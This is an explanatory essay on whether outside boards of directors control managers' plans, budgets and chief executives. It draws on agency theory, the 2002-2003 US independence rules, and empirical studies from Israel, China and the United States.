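# Outside boards as a check on management's plans and budgets

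## What is an outside board, and what is it meant to control?

A board of directors is the group to whom an organisation's managers answer. Companies, universities, hospitals, charities and mutual insurers have boards. Shareholders elect a company's directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so either its members elect the board or the sitting directors choose their successors. Directors typically meet several times a year to approve the largest decisions, review results, and appoint and pay the chief executive. An outside board is one on which most directors do not work for the organisation. Executives run the organisation between meetings and produce most of the information the directors see, so it is unclear whether an outside board can make executives plan, keep to a budget and answer for results.

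### Who sits on a board

An inside director, such as the chief executive, works for the organisation, while an outside director does not. An independent director is an outside director who also has no business or family tie that the applicable rules treat as compromising judgment.

Many outside directors are not independent. A partner in the law firm that handles a company's contracts counts as an outside director if she sits on its board, because she is not on the company's payroll, but her firm's fees depend on the goodwill of the executives whose work she has to judge. The same distinction applies to nonprofits. On a university's board of trustees, the president is an inside director, a retired judge is an outside director, and a builder with the campus construction contract is an outside director but not an independent one.

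Companies often want directors with outside connections. The legal scholar Lynne Dallas, in *The Multiple Roles of Corporate Boards of Directors*, distinguished monitoring managers from two other board jobs, helping with strategy and maintaining relations with banks, customers and other outsiders. By her account, companies traditionally chose about 26 per cent of directors for their connections. The board's jobs conflict, because a banker who brings in credit is a poor monitor of the managers who borrow from him.

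Insiders had been leaving American boards for decades before any rule required it. According to figures Dallas collected, the average public company had five inside directors in 1973, three in 1993 and two (out of eleven) in 1998. Outsiders therefore already held most seats on the typical board when Enron, the energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, though Dallas thought many of Enron's outside directors had not been truly independent. German companies have one board to manage and another to supervise, but the supervisory board also includes employees and people with business ties to the company.

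### The agency problem

In 1776 Adam Smith complained that the directors of joint-stock companies, who manage other people's money, would never watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners managing their own. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with this passage and gave the complaint its modern form. It describes an agency relationship as a contract in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and make some of the decisions involved. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always decide as the principal would wish.

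When a manager owns the whole company, each dollar it spends on a needless office refit costs her a dollar. If she sells 95 per cent of the shares, each dollar spent on a refit costs her only five cents, though she still enjoys all of it.

Shareholders can spend money on monitoring a manager, and she can spend money on assurances that she will behave. Her decisions will still differ somewhat from those that would serve shareholders best, and Jensen and Meckling called the value of that difference the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring, assurances (which they called "bonding") and residual loss. Owners should not want perfect control, because past some point another dollar of monitoring saves less than a dollar of waste. Jensen and Meckling also counted budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules as monitoring, so on their account a budget is a means of control,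 whatever else managers use it for.

Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, list what managers might do with the slack: self-dealing, low effort, perquisites, and excessive growth and diversification. Excessive growth and diversification are the hardest to judge for a board reviewing plans and budgets. Theft is plainly wrong, but when a board approves a new factory, it is hard to tell whether the company needs it.

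Jensen and Meckling thought the problem existed even without shareholders, in universities, cooperatives, unions and government bureaus, and at every level of management.

### Who decides what

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, started from a puzzle. If managers who bear little of the cost of their decisions are so likely to make bad ones, why do organisations full of such managers survive? Their answer was that these organisations split each decision into four steps and do not let the same people take all four:

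1. Initiation: somebody proposes a use of resources.
2. Ratification: somebody chooses which proposals will go ahead.
3. Implementation: somebody carries them out.
4. Monitoring: somebody measures how the people responsible performed, and rewards them accordingly.

Managers initiate and implement decisions, which is called decision management. Decision control means ratifying and monitoring those decisions. The board does this at the top of the organisation, but the same split recurs lower down, where a division head approves and checks what a plant manager proposes.

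Managers make the proposals because they have detailed knowledge that matters to a decision, and much of it is hard to pass on. But if they also approved their own proposals, nothing would protect whoever bears the losses. This does not matter much in a small family firm, where the owner bears the losses from his or her own bad decisions. Fama and Jensen expected proposing and approving to be separated wherever the people deciding do not bear the losses, including in small nonprofits where it would otherwise be simpler to let one person do both. A nonprofit also relies more on its board because it lacks the outside checks that a share price and the threat of a takeover place on a listed company.

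Fama and Jensen expected the most influential directors to be insiders, because insiders know the business. They gave outside directors the narrower role of settling disputes among managers and handling matters in which managers have an obvious stake, such as executive pay and the search for a new chief executive. They also thought it natural for managers to nominate the outside directors when the system was working well.

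Outside directors need a reason to do this properly, since Smith's complaint was about directors themselves. Fama and Jensen argued that reputation gives them one. Most outside directors have senior jobs elsewhere, and a visible failure of control would lower their value in the market for such people. This seems right but incomplete, because it requires that whoever chooses directors value those who refuse management's proposals. If chief executives make the choice, a reputation for refusing may be worth little.

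### One year and one factory

Suppose that the chief executive of a listed glass manufacturer wants to build a $500 million facility. (The company and its numbers are invented.)

In spring the executives tell the board that demand for solar glass is growing and that the company should expand into it. The directors did not write this strategy, and one influential view is that they should not. Hendry and Kiel (2004), in *The Role of the Board in Firm Strategy*, cite Kenneth Andrews, a writer on business strategy, who held that a board should review strategy and monitor the process that produces it. Here the directors would ask where the demand forecast came from and what else the company could do with the money.

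In the initiation step, over the summer, the managers turn the strategy into a plan with a site, a three-year construction schedule and sales from the fourth year. In November they bring the board a budget for the coming year that includes the first $150 million. The directors can ratify it, reject it, or approve it in part or with conditions. For example, they could approve $20 million for design work and require the managers to come back with firm bids, or approve the whole project on condition that two customers sign contracts first.

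The managers then start building and report to the board every quarter. The July report shows that they have spent $95 million against a planned $70 million. The directors have to find out whether the contractors just started early or the whole project is going to cost more. Suppose it is going to cost more, and the estimate is now $650 million. The board can accept the new figure, demand savings elsewhere, or stop the work and write off what the company has spent. At the end of the year, the directors who set executive pay compare results with the plan and decide on the chief executive's bonus. If the board has lost confidence in him, it can dismiss him. The process starts again the next spring, when the managers can argue that the factory should be finished because it is already half built.

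Hendry and Kiel distinguish two ways a board can control such a year. Under strategic control, the directors judge what managers do, including how well they reason about the choice they face. Under financial control, they judge outcomes against targets. Hendry and Kiel argue that which one a board favours depends on its power, on how uncertain the business is, and on information asymmetry, the gap between what managers and directors know about the organisation. Financial control is much easier for an outsider, who can read a variance report without knowing how to make glass. Its weakness is that directors see the results only after the money has gone, $95 million of it by July.

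### What the law provides

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where section 141(a) of the *General Corporation Law* makes the board responsible for managing the corporation's business or directing those who do. Directors act by majority vote, so a single director who objects can ask questions but cannot stop operations alone. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove directors without giving a reason. The same provisions apply by default to nonprofit corporations, with members in place of shareholders.

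Founders can depart from the default by writing a charter that gives some of the board's powers to other people or lets the holders of one class of shares elect particular directors. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, must also balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

*The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to its corporate law, lists establishing and overseeing long-term business plans and hiring and firing executives among the board's decisions. It also explains that under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even if it turns out badly, when most of the directors have no conflict of interest and act with due care and in good faith. Directors should read management's information critically, but courts generally step in only for gross negligence. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code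 fully protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. Directors therefore have ample power to refuse the $500 million and face very little legal risk if they grant it.

### The independence rules of 2002–2003

Stock exchanges, meanwhile, considered who should serve as directors. In February 2002, after Enron and other corporate failures, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, asked the exchanges to review their standards for listed companies. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq filed proposals that year. In the meantime, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the SEC then barred exchanges from listing companies whose audit committees, which oversee the accounts, did not meet set requirements. The SEC (2003) announced on 4 November 2003 that it had approved the exchanges' new rules.

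The full order, in the Federal Register (2003), required a majority of independent directors on the board of each listed company. At the NYSE, the board itself must determine that a director has no material relationship with the company, and certain ties rule a director out whatever the board thinks. In the rules as first adopted, these included:

- employment by the company within the past three years, or an immediate family member's employment there as an executive officer;
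- direct pay from the company, beyond directors' fees and the like, of more than $100,000 a year (Nasdaq set its limit at $60,000);
- a senior position at a firm that does substantial business with the company.

Nasdaq counted business as substantial if the payments exceeded $200,000 or 5 per cent of the recipient's revenue, whichever was more. If the firm of the law partner described earlier had revenue of $50 million, it could bill the company $2.4 million a year without exceeding that limit, although she could not sit on the audit committee. Neither exchange's list included a test for friendship.

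The NYSE also required audit, executive pay and nominating committees made up entirely of independent directors, and regular meetings of the non-management directors without executives present. Most companies had to comply by their first annual meeting after 15 January 2004 or by 31 October 2004, whichever came first. Companies in which one holder or group had more than half of the votes could opt out of the independent majority, but they still needed an independent audit committee. Because the rules forced only some boards to change, economists could later use them to measure the effects of independent directors.

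The NYSE's current manual still requires listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, on the grounds that this improves oversight and reduces damaging conflicts of interest. The rule doesn't apply to private companies or nonprofits. It mostly addresses directors' motives. Audit committee members must be able to read accounts, but a director can pass every independence test without knowing anything about the company's business.

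### Four signs that a board constrains management

A board can have the legal powers, the independent majority and the full calendar of meetings and still approve whatever comes before it. Better evidence comes from events in which managers wanted one thing and got another:

- The board changes a plan. The managers asked for $500 million and left with $20 million and a list of questions.
- The board holds a budget. The managers overspend, or ask for more, and the directors make them find the difference.
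- The board stops a project, before it starts or (harder) after the company has sunk money into it.
- The board removes a chief executive who wanted to stay.

Cuts to a plan, spending that stays within budget, and the dismissal of a chief executive can all be misleading signs of board control. Managers who expect cuts may pad their request, so the plan the board trims to $450 million may be the one they wanted all along. With enough padding, they can also stay within budget without any pressure from the board. Directors may dismiss a chief executive only after large shareholders insist on it, in which case the shareholders deserve the credit.

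The absence of all four is even harder to interpret. The directors may be inattentive, or the chief executive may know them well enough never to propose anything they would refuse. In the second case, the board would constrain management a good deal while leaving almost no trace in its minutes. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence about what managers would have done under a different board.

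## What do boards do with the plans that managers bring them?

The management professor Myles Mace interviewed chief executives and directors for *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971) and found that directors mostly gave advice. The typical board did not set objectives, strategies or policies, and its members rarely asked discerning questions. Hendry and Kiel report that the boards he studied typically took part in strategy only in a crisis.

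What people say about boards in interviews may not match what boards do. Henke (1986), in *Involving the Board of Directors in Strategic Planning*, studied more than 225 American companies. Most of the chairmen told him that their boards played no part in strategic planning, but he found that in practice they did.

### Inside eleven boardrooms

*What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) is based on minutes rather than interviews. Eleven Israeli companies each supplied one year of uncensored minutes from between 2007 and 2009, which recorded what everyone in the room said. The Israeli government owned nine of the companies outright and about half of the other two. An earlier working paper, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), gives the method and detailed counts for 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, at which directors dealt with 2,459 items. The law barred the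 chief executives from sitting on these boards, so they had no vote, but they attended almost every meeting.

Schwartz-Ziv coded every item herself and went over the coding at least twice. She recorded the topic, whether the directors made a decision or only heard an update, how many options they had, and whether they asked for more information. For decisions, she also recorded whether the vote was unanimous and whether it followed the chief executive's proposal fully, partly or not at all. If the directors slightly revised a proposal, for example by changing some details of a lease, she counted it as a minor initiative, and if they actively helped work out what the company should do, she counted it as a major one.

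Of the 2,459 items, 69 per cent were supervisory, meaning that the directors were checking work that other people do, such as audits, financial reports and contracts. These included formalities such as approving the minutes of the last meeting, but without them the supervisory share of all items is still about 64 per cent. The rest were managerial, a category that included budgets, projects, strategy, and hiring and firing executives. Only 15 items concerned strategy as such.

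When managers wanted a decision, they offered the directors a single option 99 per cent of the time. The directors disagreed with the chief executive, wholly or in part, in 2.5 per cent of decisions. (The working paper's abstract gives 3.3 per cent, but in the body of the paper that is the share of votes that were not unanimous.) The table pools the eleven companies and shows, for each topic, how often directors did more than listen and agree.

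| Topic | Items | Directors asked for more information | Directors took an initiative | Decisions at least partly against the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and contracts | 685 | 18% | 12% | 2.0% |
| Business, including projects and strategy | 587 | 11% | 7% | 1.0% |
| Finance, including budgets | 363 | 13% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Personnel and benefits | 463 | 9% | 14% | 4.5% |
| Formalities | 361 | 0% | 1% | 0.6% |

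The directors rejected proposals about the business itself less often than proposals about money or staff. They also had fewer chances to do so, because two-thirds of the business items reached them as updates. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive negotiated with several candidates, chose one, and told the board which one and why. The directors' only decision was to approve the legal papers two meetings later. At another company, the directors spent parts of two meetings on which employees should get a company car. This surely mattered less than the choice of partner, but any director could have an opinion about it. The directors compared the policy with those of other companies and wrote a new one.

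Directors seem to have disliked choosing between options, even when they got the chance. Some asked to see alternatives, but they usually wanted management to say which one it preferred. In one company, the people preparing the accounts disagreed about assumptions that would change the results dramatically, and they asked the board to pick one of two sets. The directors told them to agree among themselves, and chose only after the dispute had gone on for several months.

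Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that in 63 per cent of meetings, the directors asked for more information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once. They conclude that boards are "active monitors". This is fair, but the 63 per cent makes the boards sound busier than they were, because an average meeting covered six items and the directors did one of these three things on about 19 per cent of items. Companies also differed a lot, with directors asking for more information on 1 per cent of items at one company and 21 per cent at another.

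These boards were unusual because government ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on how they or the company performed. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. The working paper also reports that when outside directors, as it defines them, made up a larger share of those at a meeting, the board asked for less information, took fewer initiatives and disagreed with the chief executive less. This result should worry supporters of outside boards, but the paper doesn't discuss it, and eleven companies are too few to settle the matter.

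### What low dissent means

A long run of approvals may come from passive directors or from managers who propose only what the board will accept. Votes can also hide disagreement, as two budgets in the Israeli minutes show. At both companies, the directors thought the chief executive's proposed annual budget needed substantial cuts. At one, they made him prepare a new budget with large cuts, some of which they specified. At the other, he replied that their intervention verged on a vote of no confidence in him, and they approved his budget. Schwartz-Ziv codes the second case as agreement, though the directors had paid attention to the budget and then given way. More generally, directors often argued before a vote, and those in the minority then voted with the majority.

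Directors may also approve plans because they are judging the manager rather than the plan. In several of the economic models that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach tested, the board lets the chief executive do as he likes, watches the results, and then decides whether to keep him. The minutes fit these models reasonably well. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive during the year or were in the process of doing so, and in at least two cases the board had forced him out without saying so publicly. One of these men was good at launching projects and bad at daily operations. The directors agreed that he was the wrong person, and some of them told him so several times. He found another job, and the company announced that he was leaving and thanked him. On this view, a board that approves almost every proposal can still replace the chief executive, but it does so only after his plans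 have gone wrong.

A board may approve nearly every plan because its directors are passive, or because managers drop or scale back what they expect directors to reject. To tell which, a researcher would have to look at the proposals as well as the votes. If managers anticipate objections, some plans should shrink or disappear between the first draft and the board papers. A researcher could also compare plans before and after a company replaces a compliant-looking board with well-known sceptics. If the old directors had been restraining management, the new plans should look much like the old ones. If they had been passive, managers should start either asking for less or losing votes. Approval rates alone would not distinguish the two cases, because managers who adapt quickly enough will go on winning nearly every vote.

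### Recorded dissent in China

Researchers rarely see inside boardrooms, but since 2004 China's securities regulator has required listed companies to disclose how their independent directors vote. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, identified all 859 proposals between 2004 and 2012 on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. Such dissent occurred in about 0.6 per cent of board meetings, and about 5.9 per cent of independent directors dissented at least once in the nine years. If an average meeting considered 3.6 proposals, as a 2004 survey suggests, independent directors dissented on roughly one proposal in 400. This is far below the rate of split votes in the Israeli minutes, perhaps partly because the Chinese votes were public.

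When independent directors did object, it was usually about something important. Investments, mergers and restructuring made up 30 per cent of the contested proposals, and deals with related parties another 16 per cent. Still, 92 per cent of the contested proposals passed. Independent directors typically held three of nine seats, and in most cases only one of them dissented.

Jiang and colleagues then compared directors who voted on the same proposal, which rules out differences between companies, boards and plans as explanations. Younger directors dissented more than older ones, and well-known directors more than obscure ones. Lawyers dissented the most, and people who ran other companies the least. Chinese independent directors can serve only two three-year terms at a company. Those in their first term, who still needed management's goodwill to be reappointed, were about five percentage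 points less likely to dissent than colleagues in their second. Experience doesn't seem to explain the gap, which remained when Jiang and colleagues controlled for how long each director had served in the industry. Some directors therefore appear to approve plans to keep their seats.

However, the gap disappeared when Jiang and colleagues compared directors across different companies. Directors in their second term were no more likely to dissent than those in their first, and perhaps slightly less likely. They explain this by suggesting that managers are less likely to put a bad proposal to directors who are ready to object. If so, second-term directors restrain managers without voting against them. This is the closest thing in these data to evidence that managers anticipate objections, but it is indirect. Companies differ in many ways besides their directors' terms, and Jiang and colleagues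 accept that the comparison cannot establish a cause.

Managers had good reason to avoid a split vote, even when a lone dissenter could not block their plan. Share prices fell by 2.0 to 2.6 per cent on average around the announcement of a split vote, banks lent the companies less afterwards, and the regulator almost always opened an investigation.

The directors themselves had mixed fortunes:

- About 10.7 per cent of dissenters left the board before their term ended, against 7.1 per cent of colleagues who had not dissented.
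- Over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other boards than those colleagues did.
- When regulators punished a company, they penalised about 44 per cent of its independent directors. For a director who had dissented, the estimated chance was about 31 per cent.

This result somewhat supports Fama and Jensen's argument that reputation motivates outside directors, but 0.15 of a board seat is a small reward. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, another study of Chinese companies, found no long-run reward for vigilant directors. It suggests that companies may prefer lax monitors, since controlling shareholders often decide who gets a seat.

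Directors who disagree can also leave. Yang, in *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, examines a later Chinese law that raised the penalties for failing to detect false accounts. Resignations increased, especially at companies where misreporting was more likely, and dissent over financial reporting often came before a resignation. A count of votes would miss any director who resigned without first voting no.

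### Approving, shaping and initiating strategy

If directors influence plans before the vote, research on how companies make strategy should show it. Judge and Zeithaml (1992) were among the first to separate a board's part in forming a strategy from its part in evaluating one later. In the glass manufacturer example, the directors would be approving strategy if they accepted the $500 million factory as proposed, shaping it if they sent the managers back for firm bids and customer contracts, and initiating it if they had suggested solar glass themselves.

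Some scholars regard boards as rubber stamps, and others as independent thinkers who set the company's direction. Pugliese, Bezemer and colleagues (2009), in *Boards of Directors' Contribution to Strategy*, reviewed 150 articles published between 1972 and 2007 and found support for both views. The studies they cite for passive boards date mainly from the 1970s and 1980s, and those for more active boards from 1990 onwards. Boards may have become more active over that period, but the research also changed. Many studies compare the make-up of boards with outcomes such as diversification or mergers, without observing what any director did. The articles also define involvement in different ways, and some don't define it at all.

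This makes it hard to say how common each role is, but the minutes from the eleven Israeli companies offer a rough count. Approval was the normal role, at least in those companies. On average across the companies, directors slightly changed a proposal on 4.7 per cent of items and took a major initiative on 3.4 per cent. Major initiatives included issues that managers had raised as well as ones that directors had asked to discuss, so directors initiated policy on at most 3.4 per cent of items.

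Kenneth Andrews thought boards should review strategy rather than write it. In 1981 he argued that they did little of either because chief executives limited the board's involvement, outside directors knew too little about the business, and boards were reluctant to make risky long-term decisions. Hendry and Kiel found the same complaints two decades later in work by McNulty and Pettigrew (1999) and Stiles (2001), among others. They also describe a financial reason for management's dominance. A profitable company can pay for new projects out of its own earnings, so its managers don't have to persuade shareholders to put up more money.

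Judge and Talaulicar (2017), in *Board Involvement in the Strategic Decision Making Process*, blame passive boards for the disasters at Enron, the Italian food company Parmalat and the Indian computer services company Satyam. They argue that the outside directors rubber-stamped what executives proposed. In Enron's case, they cite later analyses that treated the board's failure to understand the strategy as more serious than its failure to monitor daily operations. These cases show that passivity can be ruinous, but not how often, because boards that approve sound plans without much discussion don't attract inquiries.

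Judge and Talaulicar also warn against too much board involvement. They cite an estimate that about half of Fortune 500 companies have at least one director who tries to micromanage the executives. One explanation they give is that directors find making strategy more interesting than watching managers and waiting for a mistake.

Helping to write a plan also makes a board a less detached judge of it later, even when the directors' ideas are good, because the board has taken on part of decision management and shares responsibility for the result. If the glass company's directors had proposed solar glass themselves, they would probably find it harder to stop the factory when the estimate reached $650 million.

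## Do independent directors change how managers spend and perform?

Researchers have repeatedly checked whether companies with more independent directors earn higher profits, as they should if those directors make managers spend more carefully, and have mostly found no such pattern. Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, found that large American companies with more independent boards did no better than the rest on several measures of long-term performance. They scored each board by subtracting the share of insiders from the share of independent directors, so a board of ten with seven independent directors and two insiders would score 0.5.

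Finegold, Benson and Hecht (2007), in *Corporate Boards and Company Performance*, reviewed 105 studies published between 1989 and 2005 and found no consistent evidence that adding outsiders helps. Of the earlier pooled analyses they describe, one covering 54 studies found no link between financial performance and the mix of insiders and outsiders, whatever the size of the company. Another, covering 29, found some evidence that boards dominated by either group did better than evenly mixed ones, while two papers by Barnhart and co-authors found roughly the opposite. Finegold and colleagues read Bhagat and Black's figures for 934 companies as showing that those with more outside directors did significantly worse over the next three years, but Bhagat and Black say in their own summary only that these companies did no better.

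Independent directors could still have an effect despite these findings. Bhagat and Black also found that companies with low profits tended to make their boards more independent. Suppose that companies appoint independent directors after their return has dropped by one percentage point, and that the directors raise it by a point. A researcher comparing these companies with others would find no difference, even though the new directors had helped.

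The comparison can also make independent directors look better than they are. Guo and Masulis (2013) point out in *Board Structure and Monitoring* that directors who care about their reputations may prefer to join boards that already watch managers closely. Those boards would be both strict and independent, but independence wouldn't have made them strict. Or each company may already have the board that suits it, with more insiders where the business is hard to understand. Profits would then be unrelated to independence, but a law that gave every company the same kind of board would still hurt some of them.

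### A natural experiment

To get around these problems, economists look for a natural experiment, an outside event that changes some organisations and not others, such as the American rules of 2002–2003. In a 2007 draft of *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, the share of listed companies in the data with a majority of independent directors rose from about 76 per cent in 2000 to 94 per cent in 2005. Many of the companies that changed did so because the rules required it, whether or not their profits had fallen.

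The table uses invented numbers to show how an economist would apply this. Return on assets is a year's profit as a percentage of what the company owns.

| | Return on assets before the rules | Return on assets after the rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that already had an independent majority | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| Companies that had to create one | 8% | 10% | +2 points |

Profit rose by two points at the companies with new directors, shown in the second row. It also rose by two points at the companies in the first row, which didn't change their boards, perhaps because the economy was recovering. The estimated effect of the new directors is the second change minus the first, which is zero. Because this method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels, it also accounts for the first group having been more profitable all along.

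The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the rules, which nobody can check directly. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, warn that the companies the rules affected had chosen their earlier boards when others were already moving towards independence, so they probably differed in other ways too. The reforms also changed who was willing to serve. *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of SOX*, which uses data on more than eight thousand companies, reports that directors' workload and liability rose after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that boards came to include more lawyers and financial experts and fewer executives from other companies. A company that had to find new directors in 2003 therefore got a different kind of director as well as a more independent one.

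### When outsiders help and when they hurt

The published version of the paper, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), reports that adding outside directors improved performance at companies that outsiders could easily learn about, and worsened it at companies where information was hard to get. The invented example shows how an average can hide this. Suppose half of the companies in the second row make a simple product and go from 8 to 12 per cent, while the other half make a complicated one and stay at 8. If similar companies that didn't have to change their boards all gained two points, then the new directors raised performance by two points at the companies with simple products and lowered it by two at the others, so the average effect is still zero.

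To measure how hard it was to learn about a company, Duchin and colleagues used the forecasts of stock analysts, who predict companies' profits for investors. They counted a company as easy to learn about if many analysts followed it and their forecasts agreed and proved accurate. They then identified the companies that in 2000 didn't have the fully independent audit committee that Sarbanes-Oxley would soon require. These companies, 36 per cent of the sample, went on to raise their share of outside directors by about 11 percentage points. Duchin and colleagues used only this part of the change in boards to estimate how outside directors affected performance between 2000 and 2005.

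The 2007 draft was labelled rough, so its numbers may have changed before publication. Where information was easy to get, a ten-point increase in the share of outside directors raised return on assets by 2.9 percentage points and the company's market value, relative to its assets, by 19 per cent. Where information was hard to get, the same increase lowered return on assets by 3.9 points and relative market value by 31 per cent. The effects were small where the difficulty of getting information was moderate.

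The average board in the sample had ten members, so a ten-point increase means replacing one director. It is hard to believe that this could reduce a company's market value by almost a third, and the direction of these results is more credible than their size. The pattern also appears in simpler comparisons. Among companies that had to change their audit committees, relative market value rose by 8 per cent where information was easy to obtain and fell by 23 per cent where it was hard to obtain. But the estimates were weaker when Duchin and colleagues used the stock exchanges' requirement of an independent majority instead of the audit committee rule. That matters here because the exchange requirement, unlike the audit committee rule, changed which directors could outvote the others.

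Donald Bowen, a finance scholar, found that the average effect of having to replace directors was negative. His 2017 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?*, compares two groups of companies that both seemed to have too few independent directors. One group had to replace directors. The other could keep the same directors, with the same ties to the chief executive, because the new definition of independence happened to cover them. The second group did significantly better. If the old boards had been serving managers at shareholders' expense, that group should have done worse, because it kept those boards.

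Bowen argues that companies fell into the two groups effectively at random, and that those that replaced directors lost people who knew the business. His comparison avoids one weakness of the usual design, since neither group had met the old standard of independence. The result applies to companies that had kept insiders until the law intervened, some probably for good reasons, so it does not show that independent directors are harmful everywhere.

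### What investors think a director is worth

Investors seem to value independent directors more than Bowen's results would suggest. Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, examined how American companies' share prices reacted when a director died suddenly between 1994 and 2007. Sudden deaths are easier to interpret than resignations because a heart attack or plane crash is unlikely to be related to the company's performance, whereas a director who resigns may be leaving a company in trouble.

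The 2008 draft of *The Value of Independent Directors* describes a search of more than 5,000 newspaper articles that identified 698 directors who had died. The study then excluded deaths from cancer, other long illnesses, complications of surgery and suicide. It also checked for earlier reports of illness, so that investors would not have expected the death.

Share prices fell by an average of 0.85 per cent after the sudden death of an independent director. HKUST Business School's *The Value of Independent Directors* (2011), a summary of the research, puts the loss at about $35 million for a typical $4 billion company in the sample. The loss was larger when the director had chaired the board, sat on the audit committee or held the swing vote. When the current chief executive had appointed the director, the share price reaction was 1.8 percentage points more favourable. In the 2008 draft of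 the research, share prices didn't react significantly to the sudden deaths of insiders or of outside directors with ties to the company.

Independent directors may just be more talented, so Nguyen and Nielsen compared the same person's value on different boards. According to *Rah Firm Board Outsiders*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the paper, 30 of the directors had been outsiders at one company and insiders at another, and the estimated value of independence among them was about 5 per cent of the share price. The small sample and the size of the estimate are both reasons for doubt.

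These investors' opinions show that shareholders expected to be worse off without the director, but not what the director had been doing. Nguyen and Nielsen acknowledged in the draft that they could not separate monitoring from advice. A director who gave the chief executive excellent advice but never refused him would therefore count as valuable.

### Dismissals

The removal of a chief executive is the easiest to study of the four signs that a board constrains management, because departures are public. Guo and Masulis used the 2002–2003 rules to test whether independent boards are quicker to dismiss chief executives after poor results. They followed 1,231 NYSE and Nasdaq companies from 1996 to 2009 and sorted them by whether their boards already met each new rule at the end of 2001. They then matched companies that did not meet a rule with similar companies in the same industry that did.

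They then calculated how much a bad year raised a chief executive's risk of dismissal. Before the rules, at companies without an independent majority, a fall in share returns from the 75th percentile of the sample to the 25th raised the chance that the board would force out the chief executive in the following year by just 1.5 percentage points. After the rules, the increase was 2.4 points larger, over and above any change at companies that had complied all along. This is a small difference, roughly one extra dismissal for every 40 companies that suffer such a fall, but it more than doubles the earlier effect.

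Independence also mattered on the nominating committee, which chooses board candidates. Some companies already had an independent majority on the board but had an insider or a business associate on that committee. When the rules made them remove those people, they too became quicker to dismiss a chief executive after poor results, especially if the chief executive had sat on the committee. This fits the old complaint that managers weaken boards by helping to pick directors. Requiring independent audit and pay committees had no significant effect on dismissals.

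Quicker dismissals are not always better. Goldman (2023), in *Do Directors Respond to Stock Mispricing?*, studied 1,573 American companies and separated falls in the share price that reflected a company's real condition from falls that were noise. A typical fall caused by noise made a change of chief executive 10 per cent more likely, and the effect was stronger at companies with independent boards. Goldman suggests that independent directors may be worried about their own careers. Noise can't fully explain Guo and Masulis's result, because they found nearly the same increase when they measured performance by operating profit.

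Better-informed directors seem to make fewer mistakes of this kind. In *Monitoring Managers*, Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist (2010) studied 473 companies in 19 formerly communist countries, all financed by private equity funds, which buy stakes in companies and put their own people on the boards. A development bank that had invested in the funds kept twice-yearly summaries of what each board had learned and concluded, which showed whether directors thought a chief executive was incompetent or unlucky. The boards dismissed chief executives they thought incompetent, but did not dismiss anyone for bad luck or for decisions that had been reasonable at the time.

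At first, the law in these countries let only a majority of shareholders remove a chief executive. As countries passed laws giving boards this power, the share of chief executives dismissed each year rose from about 3 per cent to more than 13 per cent. Allowing for other differences, the chance of dismissal roughly doubled.

The changes in the law also made it possible to test whether dismissals improved performance. In a simple comparison, companies did no better after dismissing their chief executive, and perhaps slightly worse, but this comparison is skewed because boards dismiss people at companies that are already heading for trouble. Cornelli and colleagues found that the extra dismissals caused by the new laws improved performance a lot. On one measure, a dismissal nearly doubled a company's chance of success. This result assumes that the laws did not improve performance in some other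 way, such as by frightening managers into working harder, and Cornelli and colleagues present evidence against such effects.

The directors in these companies represented funds with large stakes in the outcome. Most independent directors of listed American companies own few shares and know less, so this study is better evidence of what outside directors can do under favourable conditions than of what they usually do.

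More dismissals do not necessarily mean closer oversight. In *CEO Turnover in LBOs*, Cornelli and Karakaş studied listed companies that private equity funds had bought outright. Fewer chief executives left after the purchase, and their departures depended less on performance. Where the funds were more active on the board, turnover was lower still, yet operating performance improved. Cornelli and Karakaş suggest that directors with inside information can keep a chief executive through a bad year.

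Dismissing a chief executive may also harm an ordinary outside director's career. Von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid studied forced departures at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares. Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025) reports their finding that the directors involved were more likely to stop serving on boards altogether. Those who continued typically lost seats within five years, mainly at the company that had dismissed its chief executive, and their new seats tended to be at smaller and less prestigious companies. This casts some doubt on Fama and Jensen's idea that a good reputation rewards directors for exercising control, although some of the losses may just be part of a general clear-out after a bad period. A director who sees trouble coming can also avoid the decision by leaving, and Stulz, in *The Dark Side of Outside Directors*,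 treats such departures as a real drawback of relying on outsiders.

### Plans and projects

There is less evidence on whether independent directors change how managers spend money while those managers are still in charge. Bowen provides some of the best evidence. The share of investment that went to research and acquisitions was 28.3 per cent higher at the companies that relabelled their existing directors than at comparable companies that had to replace directors.

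This could be good or bad. Managers sometimes buy other companies to build an empire, and a board that stopped them would be doing its job. But research is hard for an outsider to judge, so a director who doesn't know the business may turn down good projects along with bad ones. Bowen leans towards the second explanation because the companies that had to change also performed worse.

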